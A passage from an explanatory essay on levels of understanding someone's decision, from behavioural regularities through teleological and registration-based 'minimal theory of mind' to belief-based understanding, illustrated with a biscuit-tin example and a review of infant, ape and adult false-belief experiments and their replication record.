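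Understanding can also contain mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that if understanding a subject required every belief about it to be true, an expert with one false belief about a minor detail would not understand her own field. Catherine Elgin goes further and allows even central beliefs to be false. Her example is a seven- or eight-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but Elgin thinks the child has some grasp of evolution. An onlooker could similarly be wrong about what kind of biscuits Sam wants and still understand why he opens the red tin. Thinking that he opened it because he liked the colour would be a more serious mistake.

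Some philosophers require very little for understanding. Sliwa allows some understanding in cases like the litmus paper, and a little in the daughter's case too. This fits how people talk about understanding, but it makes "she understands" a much weaker claim than it usually sounds.

To set a useful threshold, we would have to specify what the person is supposed to understand. Knowing that Sam was hungry helps to explain why he opened a tin rather than going back out, but not why he opened the red tin rather than the blue one. We would also have to specify which changes in his situation she must be able to deal with, and how often she must be right. Someone who guessed between two tins would get all eight scenes right only one time in 256, but eight correct predictions are weak evidence of understanding if a simple rule about tins would give the same answers. We would also need to decide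 whether she must be able to explain her predictions, because otherwise Rosa could pass and Ann could fail.

Even "full" understanding needs a limit of this kind. Nobody could answer every what-if question about Sam, such as what he would do if the kitchen were on fire or if he had just learned that biscuits were poisonous. A person might fully understand why he chose one tin over the other without being able to answer most of these questions. We can't set the limit by her own feeling that she has understood, because the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter stays in the air, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong.

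## Levels of understanding a decision

Suppose the onlooker only has to understand why Sam opens the red tin and not the blue one. She could understand this at any of at least five levels:

- *Knowing a regularity.* She knows that Sam usually opens the red tin when he comes home hungry.
- *Goal-based understanding.* She knows that he is after biscuits, and expects him to do whatever will get them, given where they are.
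- *Tracking registrations.* She keeps track of where he last came across the biscuits, and expects him to look there.
- *Belief-sensitive understanding.* She knows that with the same goal he would choose differently if he believed something different.
- *Knowing the particulars.* She knows what he believes and wants on this occasion.

The levels differ in what they let her predict, explain and change about his choice. Being able to change it matters because people often want to understand a decision so they can influence it.

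### The tins with numbers

Suppose a biscuit is worth 10 to Sam. The red tin is on the counter and reaching it costs him 1, while the blue tin is on a shelf and costs him 2. He has time to open only one. His credence that the biscuits are in the red tin, meaning his degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9. His credence that they are in the blue one is 0.1. The expected value of opening a tin is his credence that the biscuits are in it, multiplied by what they are worth, minus the cost:

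- Red tin: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- Blue tin: 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1

If Sam chooses the option with the higher expected value, he opens the red tin. If his credence that the biscuits are in the red tin were *p*, the expected values would be 10*p* − 1 for red and 10(1 − *p*) − 2 for blue. These are equal when *p* = 0.45, so he would switch to the blue tin if *p* fell below that. The switching point is below 0.5 because the blue tin is harder to reach. With a credence of 0.48, he would think the biscuits slightly more likely to be in the blue tin but still open the red one, because the expected values would be 3.8 for red and 3.2 for blue.

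The goal-based onlooker knows that the biscuits are in the blue tin, so she calculates that opening it is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and opening the red one is worth 0 − 1 = −1. Sam's values for the two tins are the reverse, so she confidently predicts that he will open the blue tin when he will actually open the red one. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has used the biscuits' actual location where Sam uses his credence about it.

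The onlooker who tracks registrations predicts that Sam will choose the red tin, because he last saw the biscuits there. The belief-sensitive onlooker knows that his choice could change, but she can't predict it without knowing his credence. The onlooker who knows the particulars can do the same calculation as Sam.

### Regularities in behaviour

In *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, Butterfill uses the term *pure behaviour reading* for the ability to predict people's behaviour without any knowledge of their minds. The observer has to divide a continuous stream of movement into units, recognise that different movements can be the same kind of act, and pick out the patterns that the acts form. This ability can be impressive. For example, mountain gorillas in Rwanda watch one another and learn the many steps needed to prepare nettles so that they can eat them without being stung.

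There is no limit in principle to what someone could predict in this way. Butterfill describes an imaginary demon that knows everybody's past behaviour perfectly and has unlimited powers of thought. It could predict what Sam will do at least as well as anyone who knew his mind. But Butterfill conjectures that real animals find some patterns hard to learn, such as when one event depends on another after an arbitrary interval. For example, Sam's glimpse of the biscuits on Monday may affect which tin he opens on Friday, whatever happens in between.

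An onlooker who knows only that Sam usually opens the red tin can predict that he will do so again in similar circumstances. She has little basis for predicting what he will do in new circumstances, for example if the tin is on the roof. She can explain his choice only by saying that he usually makes it. To change it, she can interfere with whatever normally triggers it, perhaps by hiding the tin.

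### The teleological stance

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra theorize that someone could understand a goal without attributing any mental states, by taking what they call the *teleological stance*. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes an observer who relates an action to a goal state and to the constraints of physical reality. Under the *principle of rational action*, which connects these, a goal state explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable way available of reaching that state within those constraints.

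In their animation, a small circle jumps over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The jump is justified because the rectangle is in the way. If someone removes the rectangle, the principle predicts that the small circle will go straight to the large one, even if it has never done so before. An observer who had only learned that the circle jumps would expect another jump.

"Rational" here describes how well the action suits the situation. To judge this, the observer uses only her own knowledge of the obstacle and of the state the action would bring about. She does not have to think that the circle reasons or has any idea where it is going. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, therefore call the system "non-mentalistic" and propose that one-year-olds use it.

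The principle supports inferences in two directions, which Csibra and Gergely call "action-to-goal" and "goal-to-action". If Sam drags a stool to the shelf and climbs up, the onlooker can infer that he wants something on the shelf. If she already knows that he wants the tin on the shelf, she can predict that he will use the stool. Their paper *'Obsessed with goals'* argues that both inferences need further assumptions. For example, climbing on the stool would be just as good a way to get the tea next to the tin, so the action alone doesn't show which one Sam wants.

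Csibra and Gergely's 1998 paper contrasts two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to a state that comes after the crossing and justifies it. "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a state that comes before the crossing and causes it. But we also judge the second answer by whether being on the other side would justify crossing. Csibra and Gergely therefore think that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires extend teleological explanations, such as the first answer. The observer treats the goal as the content of a desire and the relevant facts as the content of beliefs, and can then include false beliefs.

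One objection is that "to get to the other side" could just be short for an explanation that mentions a desire. Csibra and Gergely admitted that their evidence was compatible with this. Their own view has the advantage of explaining how a creature could interpret goals before it understands that minds represent things.

The teleological stance fails when someone acts on a false belief or pretends. Nothing about the actual kitchen justifies opening the red tin to get biscuits. The onlooker might conclude that Sam didn't want biscuits, and so get his goal wrong too. *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2016) describes a similar problem with Ayesha, who wants some chocolate and looks for it behind a red screen when it is behind a green one. Someone who ignored her false belief could not correctly identify her goal from what she does.

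Goal-based understanding explains why Sam opens tins instead of, say, watering the plants. It also lets the onlooker influence him, but only by physical means. She could put the blue tin so high that reaching it cost 12. She would then expect him not to try, because even finding the biscuits would leave him worse off by 2. Csibra and Gergely point out that someone who understands beliefs and desires can also influence people by informing them, making promises or pleading.

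### Minimal theory of mind

In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) ask what an onlooker could represent, other than beliefs themselves, that would let her keep track of beliefs. They compare this to avoiding poisonous food. Someone with no idea of what a toxin is could avoid a lot of poisonous food by its smell, and so track toxicity by representing odours.

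They imagine a person called Lucky, who at first can represent only behaviour, and then add principles one at a time. (The paper mentions five principles but spells out four.) The principles need not be strictly true, and Lucky need not be able to state them. They only have to give useful predictions in a limited range of situations.

Lucky treats bodily movements as units directed at outcomes. The goal of a movement is the outcome it has the function of bringing about. On the simplest account, a movement has this function if actions of its type have brought about the outcome in the past and it happens partly because they did. If reaching into tins has got Sam biscuits before, and he reaches into one now partly for that reason, then the goal of his reach is to get biscuits. Lucky can treat the reach as having this goal without representing an intention in Sam's mind.

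**An agent must have encountered an object to act on it.** An object is in an agent's *field* if he is facing it, it is close enough and well enough lit, and nothing opaque is in the way. An agent *encounters* whatever is in his field. His field is roughly what he can see, but Lucky does not need to know anything about how things look to him or whether his eyes might deceive him. She expects that a guest who has never encountered the biscuits won't go after them, so if she wants to keep them for herself, she can hide them before he arrives.

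**Success requires correct registration.** Sam *registers* the biscuits at a place if and only if he most recently encountered them there. The registration is correct if they are still there. Lucky treats correct registration as a condition of success, so after someone moves the biscuits she predicts that Sam will fail to get them. If he goes straight to the right tin, she can infer that he registered the biscuits there. She can now also keep them from him by moving them while he is out, but she cannot yet predict where he will look.

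When Sam has a goal that involves the biscuits, he acts as if they were where he registers them. This lets Lucky predict that Sam will open the red tin, without thinking of him as believing anything.

So Lucky gets Sam's choice right where the goal-based onlooker got it wrong, and can explain it by where he last encountered the biscuits. But registration doesn't come in degrees. Suppose Sam saw the biscuits go into the red tin but suspects that Ann has moved them, and his credence that they are still there is only 0.4. The red tin is worth 3 to him and the blue tin 4, so he opens the blue one. If Lucky goes by his last encounter with the biscuits, she still predicts red. Sam also can't register something that doesn't exist, so registration cannot explain why he looks in the tin for a cake that never existed.

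John Michael raised another problem, hearsay, in Brains' *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, an online discussion of the paper. He asked how Lucky could cope with someone who has merely heard that an object has moved, if registration depends on the last encounter. Butterfill replied that all the principles together define registration, with later ones overriding earlier ones when they conflict, so registrations can have sources other than encounters. This makes the theory more flexible, but unless it specifies which other sources count, we can't tell what Lucky should predict when a friend tells Sam that the biscuits are in the blue tin.

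### A tin with two colours

Butterfill and Apperly predict that someone like Lucky will fail when an agent knows one thing under two identities. In their example, Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore. Charly is Samantha, but it does not follow that Mitch believes Samantha is in Baltimore, because he may not know that they are the same person. If he *registers* Charly in Baltimore, however, he also registers Samantha there. Registration is a relation to the person herself, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is also standing to the left of Samantha, even if he doesn't know that they are the same person.

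We can see the effect on Lucky's predictions by changing Sam's story. Suppose Sam wants a tin that is red on one side and green on the other. He has seen only its red side, and he last saw it on the shelf. While he is out, someone puts it on the table with the green side facing the door. When he comes back, he sees the tin on the table, thinks it is a different one, and goes to the shelf.

Lucky expects Sam to go to the table, because he has just encountered that very tin there and so registers it there. She can't correct this prediction by saying that he registers the red tin on the shelf and the green tin on the table, because there is only one tin. To make sense of what Sam does, she needs to see that he has two ways of thinking about the tin and doesn't know that they pick out the same thing.

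Butterfill and Apperly suggest a similar test for infants, using a puppet that looks like one person from one side and someone else from the other. An infant who does not understand mistakes about identity should be surprised when someone who has watched the puppet leave still reaches behind a screen for the "other" one.

Zawidzki, in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, argues that an observer could pass the test without attributing any belief about identity. She might treat the two sides of the puppet as two objects stuck together, and suppose that the other person hasn't registered the connection. Lucky could likewise treat the red and green sides of the tin as separate objects, and suppose that Sam last encountered the red one on the shelf.

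This is a good objection to the test, because we can't easily find out how an infant divides the world into objects. It is less damaging to the claim about registration itself. If Lucky takes the tin to be a single object, her principles still give the wrong prediction. And if we let her register any connection or way of appearing she needs to pass, it becomes harder to say how registration differs from belief.

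### Whether registration is about the mind

Spaulding, in *Commentary on "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, doubts that a minimal theory of mind is a real alternative to behavioural rules. Her example of such a rule, that people look for objects where they last left them, relates a person, an object and a place without mentioning the mind. Registration is also a relation between these three things, so she thinks that someone who explains animals' behaviour by rules could accept all of Butterfill and Apperly's principles.

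In the online discussion, Butterfill replies in part that registration comes between the encounter that produces it and the action that results, as a mental state would. This might matter because an intermediate state reduces the number of connections to learn. Suppose Sam could come across the biscuits in five ways and might do six things about them, such as eating one or offering one to a guest. A separate rule for each combination would make 5 × 6 = 30 rules. If each encounter produces a registration and each action depends on it, there are only 5 + 6 = 11 connections.

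Zawidzki denies that a state must be mental just because it comes between a cause and a piece of behaviour. An incorrect registration could just be a relation between Sam and a situation that doesn't exist, much as a goal relates an action to a situation that doesn't exist yet. Butterfill accepted in the discussion that this intermediate role isn't enough to make something mental, since swallowing something can have causes and effects in behaviour without being a mental state. He admitted that the paper was wrong to rely on this criterion, but maintained that registrations resemble mental states in other ways. He also doubted that the division between the mental and the behavioural is clear enough to settle the matter.

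Another participant, Enoch Lambert, asked why registrations are not representations, given that they can be correct or incorrect. Butterfill agreed that the paper should not have flatly denied that they are. He still thought that representing a registration would not be metarepresentation in Perner's sense. This seems right, because Lucky need only compare where Sam last encountered the biscuits with where they are now, and she could do that without thinking of anything in Sam as representing the biscuits.

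Zawidzki's more basic worry is that tracking and representing may not be different. On Millikan's theory, if responding to bad smells helped an animal's ancestors because it kept them away from toxins, the response represents toxicity, even though it works by smell. By the same reasoning, Lucky's states might represent beliefs if they evolved because they helped her ancestors deal with what others believed.

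Butterfill defines tracking more loosely. You track someone's mental state if a process in you depends, not by accident, on whether they are in that state. Cameron Buckner suggested in the online discussion that representing a hidden state also requires an open-ended ability to learn new signs of it. Butterfill agreed that this may depend on one's theory of representation. But even if Lucky's states represent beliefs under Millikan's theory, she still can't cope with the two-coloured tin, so she lacks much of what the concept of belief would give her.

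Zawidzki points out that an infant might have the full concept of belief and make mistakes only because its memory or attention is limited. Butterfill replies that researchers can compare two tasks that are equally demanding but differ in whether they involve belief. If an infant fails only the task about belief, limited memory or attention is a less likely explanation.

### Belief-sensitivity as a claim about a function

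Lucky predicts Sam's choice without the concept of belief. The belief-sensitive onlooker has the concept but may be unable to predict his choice. We can state what she knows using a *choice function*, which gives the option Sam would choose for each combination of beliefs and goal. If *c*(*b*, *g*) is what he would choose with beliefs *b* and goal *g*, then his choice is belief-sensitive when:

> For a fixed goal *g*, there are beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂ such that *c*(*b*₁, *g*) ≠ *c*(*b*₂, *g*).

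With the numbers above, he chooses the red tin if his credence in it is 0.9 and the blue one if it is 0.2, so his choice is belief-sensitive. The onlooker doesn't need to know his actual credence to know this. Similarly, a traveller can know that the trains run at different times on Sundays without knowing when any train leaves.

She can reach this conclusion by general reasoning. Sam wants the biscuits, he can't see into the tins, and the difference in cost is too small to determine his choice by itself. So what he does must depend on where he thinks the biscuits are. If she also knows the costs and what a biscuit is worth to him, she can work out that he switches at 0.45. She then knows the entire choice function for this decision but still doesn't know what Sam believes.

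She learns much less than this from belief-sensitivity alone. Suppose Sam either thinks the biscuits are in the red tin or thinks they are in the blue one, and will open one tin. There are four possible choice functions: he could always open the red tin, always open the blue one, open the tin he thinks has the biscuits, or open the other one. Belief-sensitivity rules out only the first two. He might still open the tin he thinks has the biscuits or, if he is on a diet and wants to avoid them, the other one. Even if she learned that he thinks they are in the red tin, she couldn't predict his choice without knowing which of these he is doing.

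The claim also has to specify which beliefs might vary, because almost any choice would change under some belief. For example, Sam would presumably leave the red tin alone if he thought it was full of wasps. The claim that his choice depends on his beliefs about *where the biscuits are* is more informative, and it can be false. Suppose Ann offers him a reward worth 20 for opening the red tin. Opening it is now worth at least 19 to him, while opening the blue tin is worth at most 8, so he will open the red one wherever he thinks the biscuits are.

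Belief-sensitive understanding meets the conceptual constraint because the onlooker thinks of Sam as someone whose beliefs affect what he does. It does not include the content of any of those beliefs. She can explain his choice of tin by saying that it depended on where he thought the biscuits were, but the same explanation would be just as true if he had opened the blue one. She knows that telling him something might change his mind, but not what to tell him. "They're in the red tin" will make little difference if he is already nearly sure of it.

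### Knowing the particulars

An onlooker who knows that Sam wants biscuits and that he is fairly sure they are in the red tin can predict and explain his choice. She does not need to know his exact credence, because he would make the same choice with any credence above 0.45. For the same reason, she could not work out from seeing him open the tin that his credence is 0.9, even if she knew the costs and what a biscuit is worth to him.

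The exact figure is more useful if she wants to change his choice. A vague rumour that lowers his credence to 0.5 won't do so, because the red tin is still worth 4 to him and the blue tin only 3. If the rumour lowers it to 0.4, he will switch to the blue tin.

She can also see that making the red tin harder to reach won't get him to the biscuits. He will keep going for it until the effort outweighs the expected benefit of 9, and then he will do nothing, because opening the blue tin is worth −1 while his credence is 0.9. But if she tells him about the move and he believes her, he will open the blue tin. The goal-based onlooker would see no need to tell him, since she expects him to open the blue tin anyway.

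### Whether the levels form a strict order

The four scenes used earlier to test the man who had the stroke show that onlookers at higher levels may not make better predictions. Their predictions should be better if each onlooker knows everything the one below her knows and a bit more, as the five levels seem to imply. The table assumes that the onlooker who knows the regularity always expects the red tin, and that registrations come only from encounters.

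| Scene | Sam opens | Regularity predicts | Goal predicts | Registration predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the biscuits from red to blue while he is out | red | red | blue | red |
| He watches the same move through the window | blue | red | blue | blue |
| He sees them in blue, and someone moves them to red after he leaves | blue | red | red | blue |
| They stay in red, but a friend convinces him they are in blue | blue | red | red | red |

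Predictions based on the regularity and on the goal are each right in one of the four scenes, but not the same one. In the original story, the onlooker who knows only Sam's habit is right, and the one who understands his goal is wrong. Predictions based on registration are right in three scenes. The belief-sensitive onlooker, whose level of understanding should be higher still, can't make a definite prediction in any scene unless she finds out what Sam believes.

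So someone like the neighbour who dropped in late can know the general principle without being able to track a particular case. It is harder to say whether someone could know the principle and be unable to track *any* case. Perhaps she could if concepts are mental representations, but if concepts are abilities, a person who could never tell what anyone believed may not have the concept of belief.

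Conversely, Lucky can track case after case, but without the concept of belief she can't know that Sam's choice depends on his beliefs. At most she could know that he would have gone elsewhere if he had last encountered the biscuits elsewhere.

Knowing the particulars without the general principle would be stranger. If someone said that Sam believes the biscuits are in the red tin, but saw no connection between that belief and which tin he will open, we would doubt that they understood the word "believes".

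Butterfill gives a more general reason not to expect a strict order. He rejects what he calls the dogma that the most sophisticated model of the mind contains everything in the simpler ones. Medieval physics is not just a rough version of modern physics, and a creature that tracks registrations need not have an approximate version of our concept of belief. A simpler model can also be worth keeping because it is easier to use. One person may use two models at once, and Butterfill and Apperly (2016) say these must be able to produce incompatible expectations about the same scene.

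Some of the levels do depend on others. Lucky's principles are about actions with goals, so without a concept of a goal she couldn't use registrations to predict what Sam will do. But an onlooker who understands beliefs doesn't have to think about them all the time. Csibra and Gergely compare this to complex numbers, which mathematicians introduced so that every real number would have a square root. Nobody has to treat 3 as a complex number whose imaginary part is zero. Similarly, when Sam has watched the biscuits go into the blue tin, the onlooker can predict his choice from where the biscuits are. Csibra and Gergely think children have to learn when this is good enough and when to switch to the harder task of working out what someone believes.

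## What infants, apes and adults grasp about others' choices

An infant or a chimpanzee can't tell us why she expects Sam to open the red tin, so psychologists infer what she understands from where and how long she looks, or which piece of food she takes. They design scenes in which onlookers at different levels of understanding would expect different things. But the same expectation often fits several levels, and much of the dispute over these experiments is about which level to attribute to the infant or ape.

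### Goals

In a study published in 1995, György Gergely and his colleagues repeatedly showed twelve-month-olds the small circle jumping over the rectangle until the infants lost interest, and then took the rectangle away. The small circle now either jumped as before or went straight to the large circle, which it had never done. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Since infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, they had probably expected the straight path. Other infants had first watched the same jump with the rectangle standing where it blocked nothing. They did not look longer at the jump in the test, so a jump over empty space is not especially interesting in itself.

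This result is evidence of goal-based understanding and not just knowledge of a regularity. It isn't evidence of any higher level of understanding, because nobody in the animation is mistaken about anything.

Infants also use goals to predict what someone will do. In *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, fifteen-month-olds saw a person grasp an object once, and then looked towards that object before she acted again. They didn't do this when she had used the back of her hand, though the movement had the same timing and path. Newer work suggests that infants also keep track of whose goal it is. The first study in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) compared how long infants looked at an outcome with one person and at an outcome with two. The difference depended on whether the infants had seen evidence of contrary goals, which is the expected result if they assume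 that one person won't want opposite things. The statistical support was weak (*p* = .044).

### What a rival has seen

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had chimpanzees compete for food. A low-ranking and a high-ranking animal faced each other with two pieces of food between them. One piece lay in the open and the other behind a barrier, where only the low-ranking animal could see it. High-ranking chimpanzees usually take any food they see, and the low-ranking ones went more often for the piece their rival couldn't see.

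In further experiments, published in 2001, the food was always behind a barrier and the researchers varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Subordinates were more willing to go for food if the dominant had not watched a person hide it, or had watched but had not seen it later moved to a new place. They also adjusted when the researchers replaced a dominant that had seen the hiding with one that hadn't. In a third experiment, subordinates chose between two hidden pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen, and they did not choose consistently.

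An animal that understood only goals would expect the dominant to go wherever the food is, so the subordinates relied on more than an understanding of goals. Their behavior when the dominants were swapped also suggests that they kept track of which animal had seen what. But they did not need to consider what a misinformed rival believes, because a rival with the wrong idea about where the food is and a rival with no idea are equally unlikely to get there first.

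Call and Tomasello made a similar distinction in a 2008 review of thirty years of research. They concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others perceive and know, but found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

A 2025 dispute shows how hard it is to establish even that apes track what others know. Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when a human partner didn't know where it was. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the training could have produced this result. In the training trials, the partner saw someone hide the food and then gave it to the bonobo even if the bonobo didn't point. The test trials with a knowledgeable partner were almost the same, so the bonobos may have learned that pointing was unnecessary in them. They would still have had to distinguish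 these trials from those with an ignorant partner, but they could have done so by noticing whether something blocked the partner's view.

### Stories about a mistaken person

In a 1983 study, Wimmer and Perner asked children to point to where a boy in a story, Maxi, would look for chocolate that his mother had moved without his knowledge. None of the three- to four-year-olds chose the right place in both versions of the story, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot* (Low and Watts, 2013) reports that later research put the change at about four years. Three-year-olds usually say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, which is the answer someone would give if they considered only his goal and the chocolate's actual location.

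Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch (2021) argue in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind* that children can pass the test without belief-sensitive understanding. On their account, young children understand that seeing leads to knowing at that moment, but not that a person goes on knowing or believing something after the situation changes. Suppose such a child watches Sam come back to the kitchen. He can't see the biscuits, so she thinks he doesn't know where they are and expects him to look in the wrong tin. If the biscuits are in the blue tin and the only other tin is red, she correctly predicts that he will look in the red one, without considering what he believes.

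We could test whether she is relying on "He'll get it wrong" by adding a yellow tin. If she is, she should choose yellow about as often as red. We could also leave the biscuits in the red tin throughout. Sam's belief would then be true, but if she relies on that rule, she should still expect him to open the blue one by mistake. Fabricius and colleagues argue that children fail tests of true belief in this way and don't understand true beliefs until middle childhood. If so, the standard two-place story test is weaker evidence for the concept of belief than its long use suggests.

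Another common test uses a familiar box with unexpected contents. In *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change* (2026), 316 children aged 40 to 61 months guessed that a well-known chocolate box held chocolate, then saw that it held crayons. They were better at saying what they had thought than what another child would think. But they had said "chocolate" a moment earlier, so some might have remembered the word rather than the belief.

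### Looking before speaking

Clements and Perner reported in 1994 that three-year-olds sometimes looked first to where a character had left an object, even when they went on to say, wrongly, that he would search in its new location. This led psychologists to test much younger children with tasks that need no words.

Onishi and Baillargeon published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. Fifteen-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. What happened next left her with either a true or a false belief about which box it was in, depending on the condition. Whether her belief was true or false, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box where, given what she had seen, she should not have expected to find the toy.

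Other experiments measure anticipatory looking, which is where a subject looks just before someone else acts. In 2016, Krupenye and colleagues tested it in chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched films in which an actor saw something go into one of two hiding places. While he was away, it moved to the other and then left the scene. When he returned, most of the apes that looked at either hiding place looked first at the one where he had last seen it. Its actual location can't explain this, because it was no longer in either place. An ape with only a goal-based understanding of the actor would have no reason to prefer that hiding place.

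Kano and colleagues (2019) made it harder to explain this by a visible cue. Apes first handled a barrier that looked solid from a distance. For some it was solid, but others found that they could see through it up close. All of them then watched a film in which the actor stood behind such a barrier while the object moved. Only the apes that had found the barrier solid expected him to search in the old place. Since both groups saw the same film, the difference must have come from what they had learned about seeing through the barrier.

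Even so, all these results fit registration, because in every case the agent acts as if the object were where she last encountered it. Kano's apes used their own experience, but only to work out whether the actor had encountered the object in its new place.

### The replication record

Many laboratories have failed to repeat the results with infants. Zimmer (2025) surveys these attempts in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. In 2018, Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished attempts, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. They counted an attempt as successful if it found all the original main effects, and as partial if it found only some. Partial and failed replications together outnumbered successful ones, whatever the method.

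Some of the failures arose before the children's understanding of beliefs could be tested. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months in two laboratories. They followed the films and methods of an influential study of two-year-olds as closely as possible, and two of that study's authors took part. Only about half of the children looked to where the agent was about to act. If children don't anticipate the agent's action, the films can't test whether they take her beliefs into account.

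ManyBabies 2, an international project whose members include researchers from both the original studies and the failed replications, set out to solve this problem. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first main result. The paper was still under review at *Child Development* in June 2025, but Zimmer, a co-author, reprints it in full.

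In a new animation, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out at one of the two exits, and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows it into the tunnel, and while the bear is out of sight, an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer looks at. Every viewer first watched four films in which the bear saw where the mouse went and followed it there.

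In the test films, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the *knowledge* version, the bear watched this. In the *ignorance* version, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel but then turned away until the mouse was in the second box. After the bear entered the tunnel, the picture froze for four seconds. If viewers kept track of what the bear knew, they should have looked more towards the mouse's exit in the knowledge version.

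The analysis included 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The statistical models in Zimmer's reprint imply the following rates for the first test film, where 50% would be chance:

| Looking towards the mouse's exit | Bear knows | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers, first look | 57% | 69% |
| Toddlers, share of looking time | 56% | 66% |
| Adults, first look | 62% | 40% |
| Adults, share of looking time | 58% | 38% |

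The adults behaved as the researchers predicted. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, was more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of a difference between the versions on both measures.

The toddlers looked towards the mouse's exit in both versions, but they did so more when the bear didn't know where the mouse was, which is the reverse of the prediction. The Bayes factor for looking time was 21, which is strong evidence for this difference. For first looks it was only 2.4, which is too weak to be conclusive. Neither the toddlers' ages nor how well they had anticipated in the first four films explained the pattern.

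The toddlers looked ahead to the correct exit in the first four films, which confirmed goal-based anticipation, whereas an earlier study in several laboratories by Ganglmayer and colleagues had found that infants anticipated an agent's path and not its goal. But the project has not found that toddlers track even what an agent knows, and it has not yet tested false beliefs.

The toddlers may have missed what the bear saw. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals about 2.5 times on average, and toddlers about 1.3 times. Adults did this more when the bear was watching, but toddlers showed no reliable difference. Schuwerk and colleagues also consider an explanation, reprinted by Zimmer, that credits the toddlers with much more understanding. The toddlers may have realised that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to signal from its box. The researchers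 say that nothing in the data directly supports this. They also think the versions were complicated enough that the result doesn't show toddlers are unable to track knowledge. A follow-up project is measuring whether toddlers' pupils widen when an agent acts unexpectedly.

In the ignorance version, adults looked more towards the wrong exit, even though the bear had no idea which box the mouse was in and so should have been equally likely to take either exit. Their gaze seems to have followed the same rule that Fabricius and colleagues attribute to young children, that someone who doesn't know will get it wrong.

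Pupil measurements have already given a mixed result with younger infants. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025), nine-month-olds' pupils widened more when a woman who knew where an object was searched in the empty place. When she had a false belief, their pupils did not differ systematically with where she searched. This would fit the idea that infants expect knowledgeable people to succeed but have no definite expectation about mistaken ones. However, the effect lasted only about half a second, and there was no difference on average over the whole period.

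### The toy with two colours

In the location experiments, registration and belief predict the same choice. Low and Watts tested the *two-systems* theory of Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill by looking for a case where the two predictions would differ. They used an object with two appearances, like the tin that is red on one side and green on the other. According to the theory, a fast system that tracks registrations is present from infancy and remains in adults, while a slower, more flexible system that represents beliefs develops from about the age of four. If the theory is right, the fast system should make mistakes about identity at any age.

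They tested 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 adults. In one version, the participants first learned that an actor always reached for a blue object and not a red one. They then saw a toy dog-robot, blue on one side and red on the other, cross from the left box to the right one with its blue side towards the actor. There it spun round where only the participants could see it, then returned to the left box with its red side towards him. The actor therefore had reason to think that there were two toys and that the blue one was still in the right-hand box, so he should have reached into that box, which was empty. But there was only one toy, and he had last encountered it going into the left-hand box, so a prediction based on registration is that he would reach there.

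The same people took a location test, in which a puppet moved a ball while the actor was on the telephone. Low and Watts recorded where each person looked in the 1.75 seconds after a signal that the actor was about to reach, then asked which box the actor would search.

| Correct | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, first look | 94% | 100% | 90% |
| Location, spoken answer | 31% | 75% | 100% |
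| Identity, first look | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Identity, spoken answer | 13% | 56% | 95% |

In the identity test, 14 of the 20 adults looked at the wrong box and then named the right one. Most three-year-olds did the opposite in the location test, looking correctly but answering incorrectly. In the identity test, only one of the 16 children in each younger group looked correctly, when about eight would have done so by chance. So these children expected the actor to go where the toy was, as the theory predicts, and weren't just confused.

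The four-year-olds' spoken answers are less impressive. Nine of the 16 children (56%) answered the question about identity correctly, which is about what guessing would produce, though Low and Watts say they had no difficulty with it. The evidence that where adults look does not match what they say is much better than the evidence that children understand mistakes about identity by four.

A defender of a single system can reply that the identity test is harder. A viewer has to remember which colour the actor likes and work out which side he saw each time, while looking at the other side herself. Adults may need more than 1.75 seconds to do this. Low and Watts answer that the identity test should take no more self-control than the location test, and that adults have plenty of self-control anyway. But the defender's point is about how long it takes to work out someone else's view, and self-control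 wouldn't speed that up.

In *Another look at the two-systems model of mindreading*, Pierre Jacob lists the theory's claims separately. They include that the early system explains infants' success, that adults have both systems, and that only the later system can represent a false belief about identity. The result bears most directly on the third claim. Adults might make quick mistakes about identity even if infants' success had some other explanation.

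Later evidence is mixed. In other tasks, three-year-olds' and adults' eye movements have reflected whether someone was wrong about an object's existence, but not about its identity. Adults' response times also follow different patterns for mistakes about location and about identity, as one might expect if adults use two systems.

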